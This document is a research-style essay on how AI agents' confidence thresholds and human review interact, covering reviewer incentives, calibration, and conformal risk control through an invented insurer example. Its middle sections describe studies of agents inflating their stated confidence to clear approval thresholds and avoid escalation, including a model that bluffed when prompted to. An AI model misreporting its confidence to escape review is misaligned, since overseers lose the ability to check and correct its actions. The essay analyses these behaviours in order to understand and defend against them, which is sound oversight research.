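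Companies that sell agents generally want them to ask for human approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when they responded to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates a system that becomes less safe when it escalates too much, although the rate at which reviewers tire is an assumption in the simulation.

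Microsoft's proposal makes sense if the system can identify which actions matter. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, which would help people save their attention for actions they can't undo. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

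### The contracting paradox

Rare errors make review harder to sustain, because a reviewer who almost never finds a mistake has little reason to look for one. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the consequence as the human-AI contracting paradox, in which paying someone to look for errors costs more as an AI system makes fewer of them. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

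Suppose that checking a claim properly costs a clerk 50 cents' worth of effort. The insurer can't see how hard the clerk tries, so it pays for each final decision that turns out to be correct. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, a clerk who approves everything still gets paid for 90% of claims. Checking raises that to 100%, so it is worth the effort only if:

pay per correct decision ≥ cost of checking / system's error rate

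The pay must be at least $5 at a 10% error rate and $50 at a 1% error rate. The insurer pays this on almost every claim, including all those where the clerk had nothing to correct.

The table assumes that a proper check catches every error and that each error does $100 of harm.

| System's error rate | Harm prevented by checking a claim | Pay needed for each correct decision | Bonus cost per claim with planted errors |
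|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $5 | $0.50 |
| 1% | $1 | $50 | $0.50 |
| 0.1% | $0.10 | $500 | $0.50 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the insurer should stop checking. Each check costs 50 cents in effort and prevents an average of 10 cents of harm, so no payment scheme could make checking worthwhile.

At a 1% error rate, a check prevents harm worth twice the effort it takes. But an insurer that pays reviewers for correct decisions would have to spend $50 to prevent $1 of harm. It would conclude that human review had become too expensive, even though its payment scheme caused the expense.

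The last column shows a remedy that Yin and colleagues propose. The insurer plants errors in a small share of claims and pays the clerk a bonus for each one caught. If it plants errors in 5% of claims and pays $10 a catch, checking earns the clerk an average of 50 cents a claim, however rare the system's own errors are. The insurer also has to pay for preparing the planted errors, which must look real enough that clerks can't spot them without checking. Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands in a similar way, but only to measure the testers' attention.

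The proof assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort and that employers can't fine them for mistakes. Real reviewers may also take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs. More elaborate pay schemes based on accuracy might slow the rise in cost, but Yin and colleagues prove that none can stop it. They tested their remedy on existing datasets with assumed reviewer behaviour, so it still needs a trial with real reviewers.

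Employees can have the same incentive as operators. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who has to do the checking but loses less from an error than the employer does. The worker may rationally stop checking, without being careless or trusting the AI too much. A slightly lower ability to spot errors can make a worker switch from checking the output to approving everything.

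Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, lists three ways managers might respond to the paradox. They can hold back more advanced AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It also advises them to reward review explicitly and to direct it at tasks where the AI is predictably weak. An operator that wants to cut its review budget could cite the paradox to justify relying on AI entirely, without having tried either measure.

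### Doctors who know the AI has abstained

An AI system can also affect a person's judgement by abstaining. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat cases of acute respiratory failure drawn from 45 real patients. Each patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them.

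Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with an AI model that scored the likelihood of each disease. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers hid 28 scores that they knew were mostly wrong and displayed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only those 28 scores.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
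| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Missed diagnosis, among patients with the disease | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding bad advice prevented the rise in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they had without any AI, a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses also rose, from 39% to 46%, but that difference was not significant.

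When the model gave no answer, some clinicians may have assumed that the patient didn't have the disease, even though all of them had correctly answered a question about what the message meant. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. This suggests that experience might solve the problem, but the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of doctors.

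An operator therefore can't rely on reviewers' error rates from before the system arrived.

The study also supports selective escalation. On the 107 predictions that the model mostly got right, clinicians who saw its scores chose the correct treatment 81% to 83% of the time, while the model was right 91% of the time. On the other 28, the model was right only 10% of the time, and clinicians did far better even when its score misled them. The researchers sorted the predictions by whether the model was right, so a real confidence score would separate them less cleanly. Clinicians may also decide differently on a ward than in a survey about hypothetical patients.

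### Telling justified loosening from cost shifting

Dropping a review is justified if the review costs more than the harm it prevents, counting harm to everyone. It is cost shifting if the review costs less than that but more than the operator's share of the harm. With c for the cost of a review and s for the operator's share of the loss, cost shifting occurs when:

(1 − p) × r × sL < c < (1 − p) × r × L

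The table applies this to claims scored between 0.90 and 0.95, for which the insurer bears 20% of the harm and each review costs $4.

| Errors that clerks catch | Insurer's gain from dropping a review | Other people's loss | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | $3.80 | $0.78 | +$3.02 |
| 60% | $3.16 | $3.36 | −$0.20 |
| 90% | $2.74 | $5.04 | −$2.30 |

The insurer gains from dropping the review in every row, so its wish to drop it is not evidence of whether it should. That depends on the catch rate, which the insurer largely controls. If it gives clerks too many claims and too little information, they will catch few errors, and the insurer can then truthfully report that review achieves very little.

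Passi and Singh write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that reviewers of AI agents must understand what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and have time to step in before a failure does damage. Without these conditions, a reviewer may mainly serve to take the blame. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A reviewer with a minute to approve the answer can't check how the agents reached it.

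An operator should therefore have to show that even good review would not be worth its cost. It should measure the catch rate on the cases that would lose review, after giving reviewers enough time, clear information and a reason to look. It should also count the cost of those improvements and the harm to people outside the company. U.S. Bank would have failed this test, because when it sampled transactions that its limits kept from investigators, they found reportable activity in at least a quarter of them.

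Auto mode does fairly well for everyday programming. Anthropic replaced programmers' approval with a classifier and measured its catch rate. In the experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than human approval did. Programmers working on their own projects also bear much of the damage from any mistakes. Anthropic has not shown that the classifier would beat well-designed approval prompts, and the case for auto mode is weaker where a mistake could harm a programmer's employer or its customers.

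An insurer that lowers its escalation threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes clerks' review of claims scoring between those values without adding another check. To justify the change with evidence like Anthropic's, it would first have to show that its clerks miss most of the errors in those claims.

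## When the system is rewarded for clearing the threshold

An insurer can leave its threshold at 0.95 and still see fewer claims reach its clerks, because the system itself produces the confidence score that is compared with the threshold. If the company that trains the system rewards it for settling claims without a person, training can raise its scores until more claims clear the threshold. The insurer's records will still show the same threshold. A coverage target gives both operators and providers a reason to use such a reward.

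### How to reward honest confidence

Rewarding a model only for right answers tends to make it overconfident. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several rewards for training small language models. Models rewarded only for being right were the most overconfident, while rewards that included a Brier score produced well-calibrated models.

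The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome. With r for the stated confidence, and y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

penalty = (r − y)²

If the answer has a true chance p of being right, the average penalty is:

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part doesn't depend on what the model states. The second is zero only when r equals p, so a model does best by stating its true chance. A score with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

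*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer and shows that the expected reward is still highest when stated confidence equals the chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination, which works because a right answer earns the same reward whatever confidence the model states. But the model gets a reward for acting without escalating only if it states high enough confidence.

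### Adding a reward for approval

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, model an agent that states its confidence before acting. If its confidence reaches the threshold t, it acts alone and earns an approval reward, a. It also pays the Brier penalty, multiplied by a weight w, on every case:

payoff = a − w(r − y)² if r ≥ t

payoff = −w(r − y)² if r < t

Suppose the agent has a 0.70 chance of being right, the threshold is 0.90, w is 1 and the approval reward is 0.05.

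| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Approval reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 | −0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The agent does best by claiming exactly 0.90. Inflating its confidence from 0.70 costs 0.04 times the calibration weight, so it pays whenever the approval reward is larger than that. With a threshold of 0.80, the cost would be only 0.01 times the weight. In general, inflating pays when:

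a > w(t − p)²

It follows that the agent inflates its confidence on every case below the threshold whose true chance of success is above:

t − √(a/w)

This is the threshold that actually applies. For the invented insurer with a threshold of 0.95, an approval reward of 0.0225 times the calibration weight would lower it to 0.80. If the system knew each claim's true chance of being right, the effect would be the same as a manager lowering the threshold to 0.80, but the setting would still be 0.95.

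This can happen without the agent understanding the threshold or intending to get around it, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward. A small increase in reported confidence may not raise the reward, since moving from 0.70 to 0.72 adds to the penalty without gaining approval. But reports usually vary randomly during training, and the occasional one above 0.90 earns the approval reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that if an honest agent's reports follow a bell curve around their average, training pushes that average up.

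### The trilemma

The paper's main theorem concerns three goals for an agent: always choosing the most valuable action, stating its true confidence, and never needing approval. If some of the most valuable actions have a chance of success below the threshold, no agent can achieve all three. It can achieve any two:

- An agent that chooses the best action and reports honestly has to escalate some cases.
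- An agent that chooses the best action and never escalates has to inflate its confidence.
- An agent that reports honestly and never escalates has to choose safer, less valuable actions. For example, a coding agent might make a minor fix instead of the redesign its user wanted.

The theorem comes close to restating what a threshold does, since an honest agent with a low chance of success won't clear it. The formula for when inflation benefits the agent is more informative. The underlying conflict was also already known. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, credit Craig Boutilier with the original model, in which an expert earns a score for accuracy but also cares about the decision the forecast leads to.

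The theorem defines calibration more strictly than usual, requiring the agent's confidence on each case to match that case's chance of success. A system that gave easy and hard cases the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, would pass a standard calibration test but would not meet this definition. If that score were above the threshold, the system would never escalate.

### Raising the threshold to compensate

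An operator that knows about the approval reward can correct for it by setting a higher threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma give an example in which the operator wants to approve actions with at least a 0.40 chance of success, and the approval reward is 0.09 times the calibration weight. The operator should set the threshold at 0.40 + √0.09, or 0.70. Agents with a chance between 0.40 and 0.70 then claim 0.70 and are approved, while for those below 0.40 the penalty for overstating their confidence that much exceeds the approval reward. The operator therefore approves the actions it wanted to, even though the stated confidence is wrong in many cases.

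This correction has little room when the desired threshold is already high, because confidence can't exceed 1. In the insurer's case, the best threshold for everyone was 0.94, so the correction works only if the approval reward is at most 0.0036 times the calibration weight. With the reward of 0.0225 used above, even a threshold of 1.00 would let through claims with an 85% chance of being right.

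Using the logarithmic score instead would help, because it sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong, so some threshold below 1 always sorts the cases correctly. But to find that threshold, the operator still has to know how large the approval reward is relative to the calibration weight, which a provider may not disclose. A single threshold can also fail if approval is worth more on some tasks than on others. An operator that saves money on each automated case also has little reason to make the correction.

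### How many cases it takes to notice

Detecting inflated confidence requires comparing it with how often the agent is right. Lovén and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed is on the order of one over the square of the gap between the two. If an agent with a 0.70 chance of success claims 0.90, the gap is 0.20 and the formula gives 25 cases. If the threshold is 0.80 and the agent claims 0.80, the gap is 0.10 and the formula gives 100. A lower threshold therefore lets the agent clear it with less inflation, which is harder to detect.

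These figures show how the requirement grows, but they are too small to use as sample sizes. The test in the proof needs about 150 and 600 cases to keep the chances of a false alarm and a miss at 5% each.

A real audit would need more cases, because inflated scores are mixed with accurate ones. Suppose half of the answers scored 0.90 really are 90% likely to be right and the other half are only 70% likely. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the gap between score and accuracy shrinks from 0.20 to 0.10, and the test needs 600 cases instead of 150. The auditor has to draw these cases at random from those the system handled alone.

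The scores can provide an earlier clue. Inflated scores cluster at or just above the threshold, because going higher increases the penalty without increasing the reward. A cluster there isn't proof of inflation, but it would be suspicious if the threshold changed and the cluster moved to the new threshold after the next round of training.

### A test on small language models

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions without training a model. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and coding, and generated up to 32 answers to each. A program then picked the answer with the highest payoff, using the known solutions to calculate the Brier penalty. The researchers tested 540 combinations of the number of answers, the approval reward, the threshold and the random seed.

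Confidence was measured as the average probability that the model assigned to each piece of text in its answer. Asking the model for its confidence had proved useless in an earlier run, where it reported 100% confidence for 93% of the selected answers.

Without an approval reward, picking the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier penalty. With the largest approval reward, four times the calibration weight, the penalty was 41% higher than with no approval reward. The picked answers also clustered just above the threshold. On questions where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the picked answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program had only one answer. Two other small models showed the same pattern, and the clustering disappeared when the program picked answers at random.

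Much of this result was built into the design, since the program was rewarded for picking answers above a threshold and picked more of them. The experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to inflate its confidence during training, a question Lovén and colleagues leave for future work. The rewards were also large. The smallest nonzero reward was 0.25 times the calibration weight, about six times what the agent with a 0.70 chance would need.

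An operator could do something similar to this setup today by having the system retry each low-scoring case several times and keep the highest-scoring attempt. Coverage would rise without any training or change to the threshold, and some of the extra cases would clear it by luck.

### Commitment and separate roles

Lovén and colleagues propose two ways to keep an agent from misreporting its confidence, both of which leave some cases unautomated. In one, called commitment, the operator decides in advance which cases the agent may handle and requires it to pass on the rest. Something outside the agent must block any breach, because the agent would still gain from inflating its confidence. The people who receive the cases must also be able to handle them well, since a reviewer who approves nearly everything would defeat the purpose.

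The alternative is to have one model do the work and a second model, the critic, estimate how likely the work is to be right. Training rewards the critic only for calibration, so it gets no extra reward when a case clears the threshold. The critic has to predict success as well as the model doing the work can. Small errors in its estimates will let through some cases that should have been stopped, mostly those near the threshold.

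An operator could still bring back the approval reward by accident. If it tried five critics and kept the one with the highest coverage, it would be selecting for inflated confidence even though no critic had been trained to be overconfident.

### The Confidence Game

Without a calibration penalty, an agent's reputation may be the only thing that keeps it honest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies how well reputation does this. In the model, a user faces two tasks in turn and can do each one alone or pay an agent to do it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. It earns the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is, and sees how well it does only after delegating.

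In the version the researchers tested, a completed task is worth 1, doing it alone subtracts 0.50 for the user's effort, and the fee is 0.10. The agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and a 15% chance on hard ones.

| Choice | User's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Do the task alone | 0.50 |
| Delegate an easy task | 0.75 |
| Delegate a hard task | 0.05 |

The user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one, so a single bluff can cancel most of the gain from two easy tasks.

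In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behaviour. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because an agent can gain by lying when the user expects every agent to be honest. An agent with a hard task can claim 85% and collect the fee. If it fails, the user attributes the failure to bad luck, and the agent keeps its reputation for honesty.

The agent bluffs on every hard task if the user would delegate to it again even after a failure. But if a failure could lose it the next fee, and it values that fee enough, it bluffs only some of the time.

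Reputation would probably restrain a deployed system even less, because an operator often doesn't find out whether a delegated task succeeded, while the user in the game always does.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success. They asked for about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of the agent's reputation and how much the first fee mattered. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, doing so 72% of the time in situations where the only equilibrium was to bluff every time.

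The prompt told the model that it was "STRATEGIC", that its report didn't have to match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The 56% rate therefore shows how one model acts when told to pursue the fee, and is not evidence that models bluff without such instructions. The rate also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across the versions the paper reports.

A second test is closer to how a confidence threshold works. The same model answered 478 mathematics questions, some of them several times, and estimated its chance of being right, both with an ordinary prompt and as part of the game. Its overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, doubled from 9.6 percentage points with the ordinary prompt to 19.2 in the game. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from a fall in accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain, and the rest came from higher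 stated confidence.

For answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, the error rate rose from 13% to 26%. An operator with a threshold of 0.90 would have seen its selective risk double without changing the threshold.

### What the 68% loss means

Arghal and colleagues also calculated that, because of the model's bluffing, a user who believed every report would lose 68% of the gain from delegation. They defined that gain as the difference between having an honest agent and having no agent.

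Most of the loss, 71%, occurs because easy and hard tasks get the same report, so even a user who knows about the bluffing can't tell them apart. If that user refuses to delegate, they lose the benefit on easy tasks too. A user who knew how often the agent bluffed, and how many agents were honest and capable, could avoid only the other 29% of the loss.

The 68% depends heavily on assumptions. The experiment measured the model's behaviour only in the first round. For the second, the researchers assumed that every strategic agent would always claim high confidence, and 66% of the loss occurs in that round. The 68% is also an average over invented mixtures of honest, dishonest, capable and less capable agents. If every agent were strategic, the loss would range from 36% of the gain when all were highly capable to 562% when none were, and at 562% users would be far better off without the agent.

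### Where deployed systems get their confidence

Neither paper examines a deployed system. Their argument applies most directly when an agent states its own confidence and benefits from stating higher confidence, but many deployed systems don't work that way. Claude Code's auto mode relies on a separate classifier, as did the best score in Alves and Vermeersch's comparison. These designs are similar to the separation of roles that Lovén and colleagues recommend.

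Some decision models produce their own scores, but their training may reward accurate ones. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), Laya's training uses a strictly proper scoring rule. Jev's developer calls its method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions but hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't check whether it rewards anything else.

The risk is greater for agents that decide for themselves when to ask for help, as Claude Code does. If a provider rewarded finished tasks and penalized each pause, the agent would probably learn to pause less. It might never state a confidence score, and then no one could compare its confidence with its results. Lovén and colleagues point out that common methods of training on human preferences include no calibration penalty, so nothing in the reward limits overconfidence.

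A separate score doesn't remove the problem if it is trained on records that count failures as successes. Suppose a vendor trains a classifier to predict whether a customer service conversation will be recorded as resolved, and records it as resolved whenever the customer stops replying. The classifier would then learn to give high scores to wrong answers that customers believe. It could have an excellent Brier score and be perfectly calibrated against the vendor's records while wrong answers kept clearing the threshold.

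## Does calibration research make loosening easier to justify?

Even honest scores can lead to less human review. Researchers who study calibration usually want the opposite. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes its framework as a way for systems to abstain or seek human oversight when they are unlikely to succeed. But an operator could use the same research as evidence that a lower threshold is safe. The argument runs as follows:

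1. Operators keep thresholds strict partly because they can't predict how many errors a lower one would cause.
2. Calibrated scores turn that unknown risk into a number.
3. A manager can weigh a number against the cost of review.
4. The operator makes that comparison while bearing only part of the harm.

If all of this is true, better calibration leads to less review, even where the review was worth its cost. There seems to be no documented case of an operator lowering a threshold because of calibration research, so the argument depends on how plausible each step is.

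### Caution that comes from not knowing

An operator that can't estimate the damage from a lower threshold may keep it high to be safe. But not knowing the error rate can also make loosening easier, because nobody can show the damage. U.S. Bank and the British police both loosened without any calibration research, and the bank stopped its tests because they kept revealing problems.

Operators therefore don't need calibration research to loosen thresholds, but it could still help them. U.S. Bank hid its alert limits from its regulator. An operator with a respectable error estimate could propose such limits openly to its lawyers, board or regulator, and some of them might accept a change they would otherwise have refused. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of how dependable AI agents are, and warns that such measures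 could "justify premature deployment" if people treat a good result as sufficient. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) reports an older, broader worry that safety work creates a false perception of safety and leads to earlier deployment.

Some of the caution is excessive, and in those cases everyone gains from a better estimate. Suppose the hypothetical insurer keeps its threshold at 0.99 because it knows nothing about claims with lower scores. If it learns that its software is wrong on only 3% of claims scoring between 0.95 and 0.99, it should automate those claims, which would leave people $6,000 better off overall.

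### Recalibration and better ranking

The term "calibration research" covers two kinds of work that affect thresholds differently. Recalibration corrects the scores without changing the order of the cases, while better ranking reorders the cases so that more of the system's mistakes end up at the bottom.

Recalibration can't make a system safer at a given level of coverage if it keeps the scores in the same order. If the insurer corrects every score this way, the 7,000 highest-scoring claims are the same as before, with the same 85 errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They also tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities and can reorder cases slightly. On three image-recognition models, it improved calibration considerably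 but barely moved the risk-coverage curve. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained models, which changes the order much more, moved the curve furthest.

A perfect ranking would put all 9,345 claims that the insurer's software gets right ahead of the 655 it gets wrong. The software could then settle 90% of claims without an error, whereas its actual ranking lets 305 errors through. No real system could rank claims perfectly, because some are ambiguous whatever the method. Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with the perfect ranking and trace the shortfall to unpredictable cases, weak models, poor ranking, small samples, and practical problems such as changed conditions.

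A system that gives every claim the same score can be perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which cases to escalate.

Recalibration changes what a threshold means, and it can send more cases to human review. Suppose another insurer's system scores 2,000 claims at 0.95, but only 88% of those decisions are right. With a threshold of 0.94, the system settles them all. After recalibration, the claims score 0.88 and all go to clerks.

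Overconfidence of this kind is common in language models. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open models, all older and smaller than today's best systems. On one set of questions people had typed into Google, the models' average confidence was 81%, but they got only 20% right. With a fixed threshold, correcting such scores would send far more cases to people. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier was underconfident, so correcting its scores would send fewer cases to people.

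A manager who sees coverage fall after recalibration can lower the threshold to 0.88, so that the system handles the 2,000 claims again instead of escalating them. The system then makes the same decisions as before, but the company now knows that 12% of them are wrong.

Calibration seems to have improved more than ranking recently. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Their ability to tell successes from failures generally improved on the 26 customer service tasks, though that is a small sample. On the research tasks, this ability did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. An operator that looked only at calibration would see progress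 on the research tasks, although a threshold would sort those cases no better than before.

### Whether calibration comes with capability

If models became calibrated simply by becoming more capable, research on calibration would make little difference to operators. *Safetywashing* (2024), a wider study of safety benchmarks, examined this question by measuring how closely two calibration metrics follow accuracy across models. Its title refers to the practice of presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety.

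| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, language models | Correlation with accuracy, image models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |
| Root mean square calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |

The root mean square error measures only the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The Brier score also rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones, and more accurate models do better on it even if they are no better calibrated. A provider that cites a better Brier score for its new model may therefore only be reporting that the model is more accurate. The analysis also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in the base models they came from.

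Later work suggests that calibration still takes deliberate effort. Rabanser and colleagues think the recent improvement probably reflects intentional work during training. *The Illusion of Certainty* (April 2026) found that only one proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6, was nearly perfectly calibrated, with average confidence and accuracy both about 84%. Many others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported very high confidence almost regardless of the question. But a model with only 8 billion parameters came close to the leading models' calibration after training with a method designed to improve it. Calibration research can therefore give operators usable confidence scores that they might not get from more capable models alone.

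### The net effect on ten thousand claims

A ranking good enough to justify less review has to offset the errors that clerks would have prevented. Clerks make mistakes too, so the insurer should count both kinds of error. With a clerk error rate of 2%, the total at threshold t is:

total errors = e(t) + 0.02 × (10,000 − n(t))

At 70% coverage, the software makes 85 errors and the clerks make 60 on the other 3,000 claims, for a total of 145. At 90% coverage, the clerks make 20, so the total falls only if the software makes fewer than 125 errors on its 9,000 claims, a selective risk below about 1.4%.

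The table adds a hypothetical system with a better ranking. It also gets 655 claims wrong overall, but more of them have low scores.

| System and coverage | Claims to clerks | Software errors | Clerk errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current ranking, 70% | 3,000 | 85 | 60 | 145 |
| Current ranking, 90% | 1,000 | 305 | 20 | 325 |
| Better ranking, 70% | 3,000 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Better ranking, 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 120 |

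With recalibration alone, the insurer would have only the options in the top two rows, and moving from 70% to 90% coverage would more than double its errors. With the better ranking, it could cut review by two thirds and still make fewer errors than it does now, or keep its current level of review and cut errors from 145 to 90.

The 1.4% limit leaves out the cost of review, so it is stricter than the break-even rule. Moving to 90% coverage saves 2,000 reviews, worth $8,000, and each error does $100 of harm. When those savings are counted, the move leaves people better off overall if selective risk at 90% coverage is below about 2.3%. The insurer bears only $20 of the harm from each error, so it comes out ahead if selective risk is below about 5.8%.

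The current system's selective risk at 90% coverage is 3.4%, which is acceptable to the insurer but too high when everyone's interests are counted. A calibrated score lets the insurer predict this figure, and a manager could present the prediction as evidence that the lower threshold is acceptable.

### Conformal risk control

An estimate of the error rate carries more weight if it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Conformal risk control is a family of methods that choose a threshold so that errors stay within a set limit. Kotte's version works much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier algorithm:

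1. The operator chooses a target error rate, α, and a small permitted chance, δ, of exceeding it.
2. It collects cases with known answers, lets the system score them, and checks which answers are wrong.
3. It starts at the highest threshold and calculates the error rate among the cases that clear it, then adds a margin for bad luck in the sample. With n such cases, the simplest margin is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).
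4. If the error rate plus the margin is within the target, the threshold passes and the operator tries the next one down. At the first failure it stops, and it uses the lowest threshold that passed.

Suppose the insurer uses its 10,000 claims as the sample, with a target of 3% and a permitted chance of 10%.

| Threshold | Claims above it | Error rate | Margin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
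| 0.95 | 7,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 3.3% |

The method chooses 0.95, although the observed error rate at 0.90 is also below 3%. A formal guarantee can therefore require more review than a simple estimate would. With 100,000 claims in the same proportions, the margin at 0.90 would shrink to 0.4%, and that threshold would pass. The insurer could justify a lower threshold by checking more claims, without improving its software.

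The guarantee applies to the average error rate among automated claims, and it holds only if new claims resemble those in the sample. Angelopoulos (2026) extends the method to a wider range of measures and describes the original algorithm as controlling an expected loss, which is also an average.

The guarantee works well on fresh cases from the same dataset. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, scoring method and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. The most effective variant certified only 80 of them, but none of the 80 exceeded its target on fresh cases. Across five different splits of the data, only 1 of 409 certified combinations exceeded its target.

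A system can meet its target on average and still do badly for one group. Singh and colleagues show this for conformal prediction, where the system returns a set of possible answers. A model can meet a 90% target overall while including the right answer for 96% of common cases but under 1% of rare ones. In fraud detection, the rare cases are the frauds. Setting a separate limit for each class raised the rate for the rarer class by an average of 61.7 percentage points, but the operator has to know which classes to separate.

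A model that slightly exceeds its risk limit overall can exceed it by much more in a subgroup. *Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag* (2026) tested predictions about patients during surgery, with a 5% limit on risk. The researchers calibrated one version of the model on operations with intravenous anaesthetics and applied it to 1,048 operations with inhaled ones. The risk was 5.22% overall, but 9.12% among 102 older patients with non-invasive blood pressure monitoring. A redesigned model reduced the overall risk to 4.16%.

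### Thresholds on new data

Kotte's most striking result is that thresholds carried over to different data missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 tests. Each test combined a model with a move to new data. Some moved from news articles to social media or Wikipedia, where the task was to pick out names of people, places and organisations. Others moved from trivia questions to Google queries. In 13 of the 14 misses, between 19% and 68% of the accepted answers were wrong, and in the other, all of them were. The remaining two tests met the target because the system answered almost nothing.

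The new tasks were very hard for these models, which got 40% to 84% of all cases wrong. Kotte proves that if a system is wrong on a share μ of all cases, it can meet a target of α only by abstaining on at least:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Even if their scores had been good enough for them to abstain only on their mistakes, the models would have had to abstain on at least 33% to 82% of cases.

The result is a poor guide to how often a valid guarantee fails when conditions change. Even on the original news and trivia data, the method could rarely certify a threshold at a 10% target, so many of the transferred thresholds probably never had a valid guarantee. The tests do show how badly a threshold can fail when an operator moves it to a harder task without checking the error rate there.

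Kotte also tested a method that adjusts the threshold as results come in, and it missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers too. But the rule as printed seems to be backwards, because too many errors lower the threshold and let the system answer more cases. In half of the transfers, the system ended up answering at least 90% of cases. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general.

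*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) reports better results for adaptive thresholds. In one test, the violation rate after conditions changed was 14.4% with a fixed threshold and 9.2% with an adaptive one. The adaptive system stayed closer to its limit by becoming stricter when cases got harder, and it intervened in 11.6% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the fixed one.

A monitor that was given the correct answer to every case, including those the system left unanswered, never exceeded the target error rate in Kotte's 16 transfers. It abstained whenever it couldn't certify the error rate. But to use it, an insurer would need the correct decision on every claim, which could cost as much as having clerks review them all.

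### Trading the number against review

Kotte's paper also gives a formula for choosing the target, which shows how easily a manager could turn an error rate into a reason for less review. The formula sets the best target at the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. The paper recommends a strict target where the cost of abstaining is low, as in extracting terms from medical records, and a looser one where it is high, as in answering customers' questions.

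A review costs the insurer $4 and an error costs it $100, so the formula gives a target of 4%. If clerks never make mistakes, as the formula assumes, the costs are as follows.

| Threshold | Average error rate | Harm from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.2% | $8,500 | $12,000 | $20,500 |
| 0.80 | 3.4% | $30,500 | $4,000 | $34,500 |

The threshold of 0.80 meets the 4% target, so the insurer would adopt it and make people $14,000 worse off overall than at 0.95. The insurer should apply the 4% limit to the next claim's chance of being wrong, which means a threshold of 0.96, but the formula applies it to the average error rate. By the time that average reaches 4%, the cost of errors equals the insurer's entire saving on review. If the insurer counted only its own $20 per error, the formula would set the target at 20%, and the software could settle every claim.

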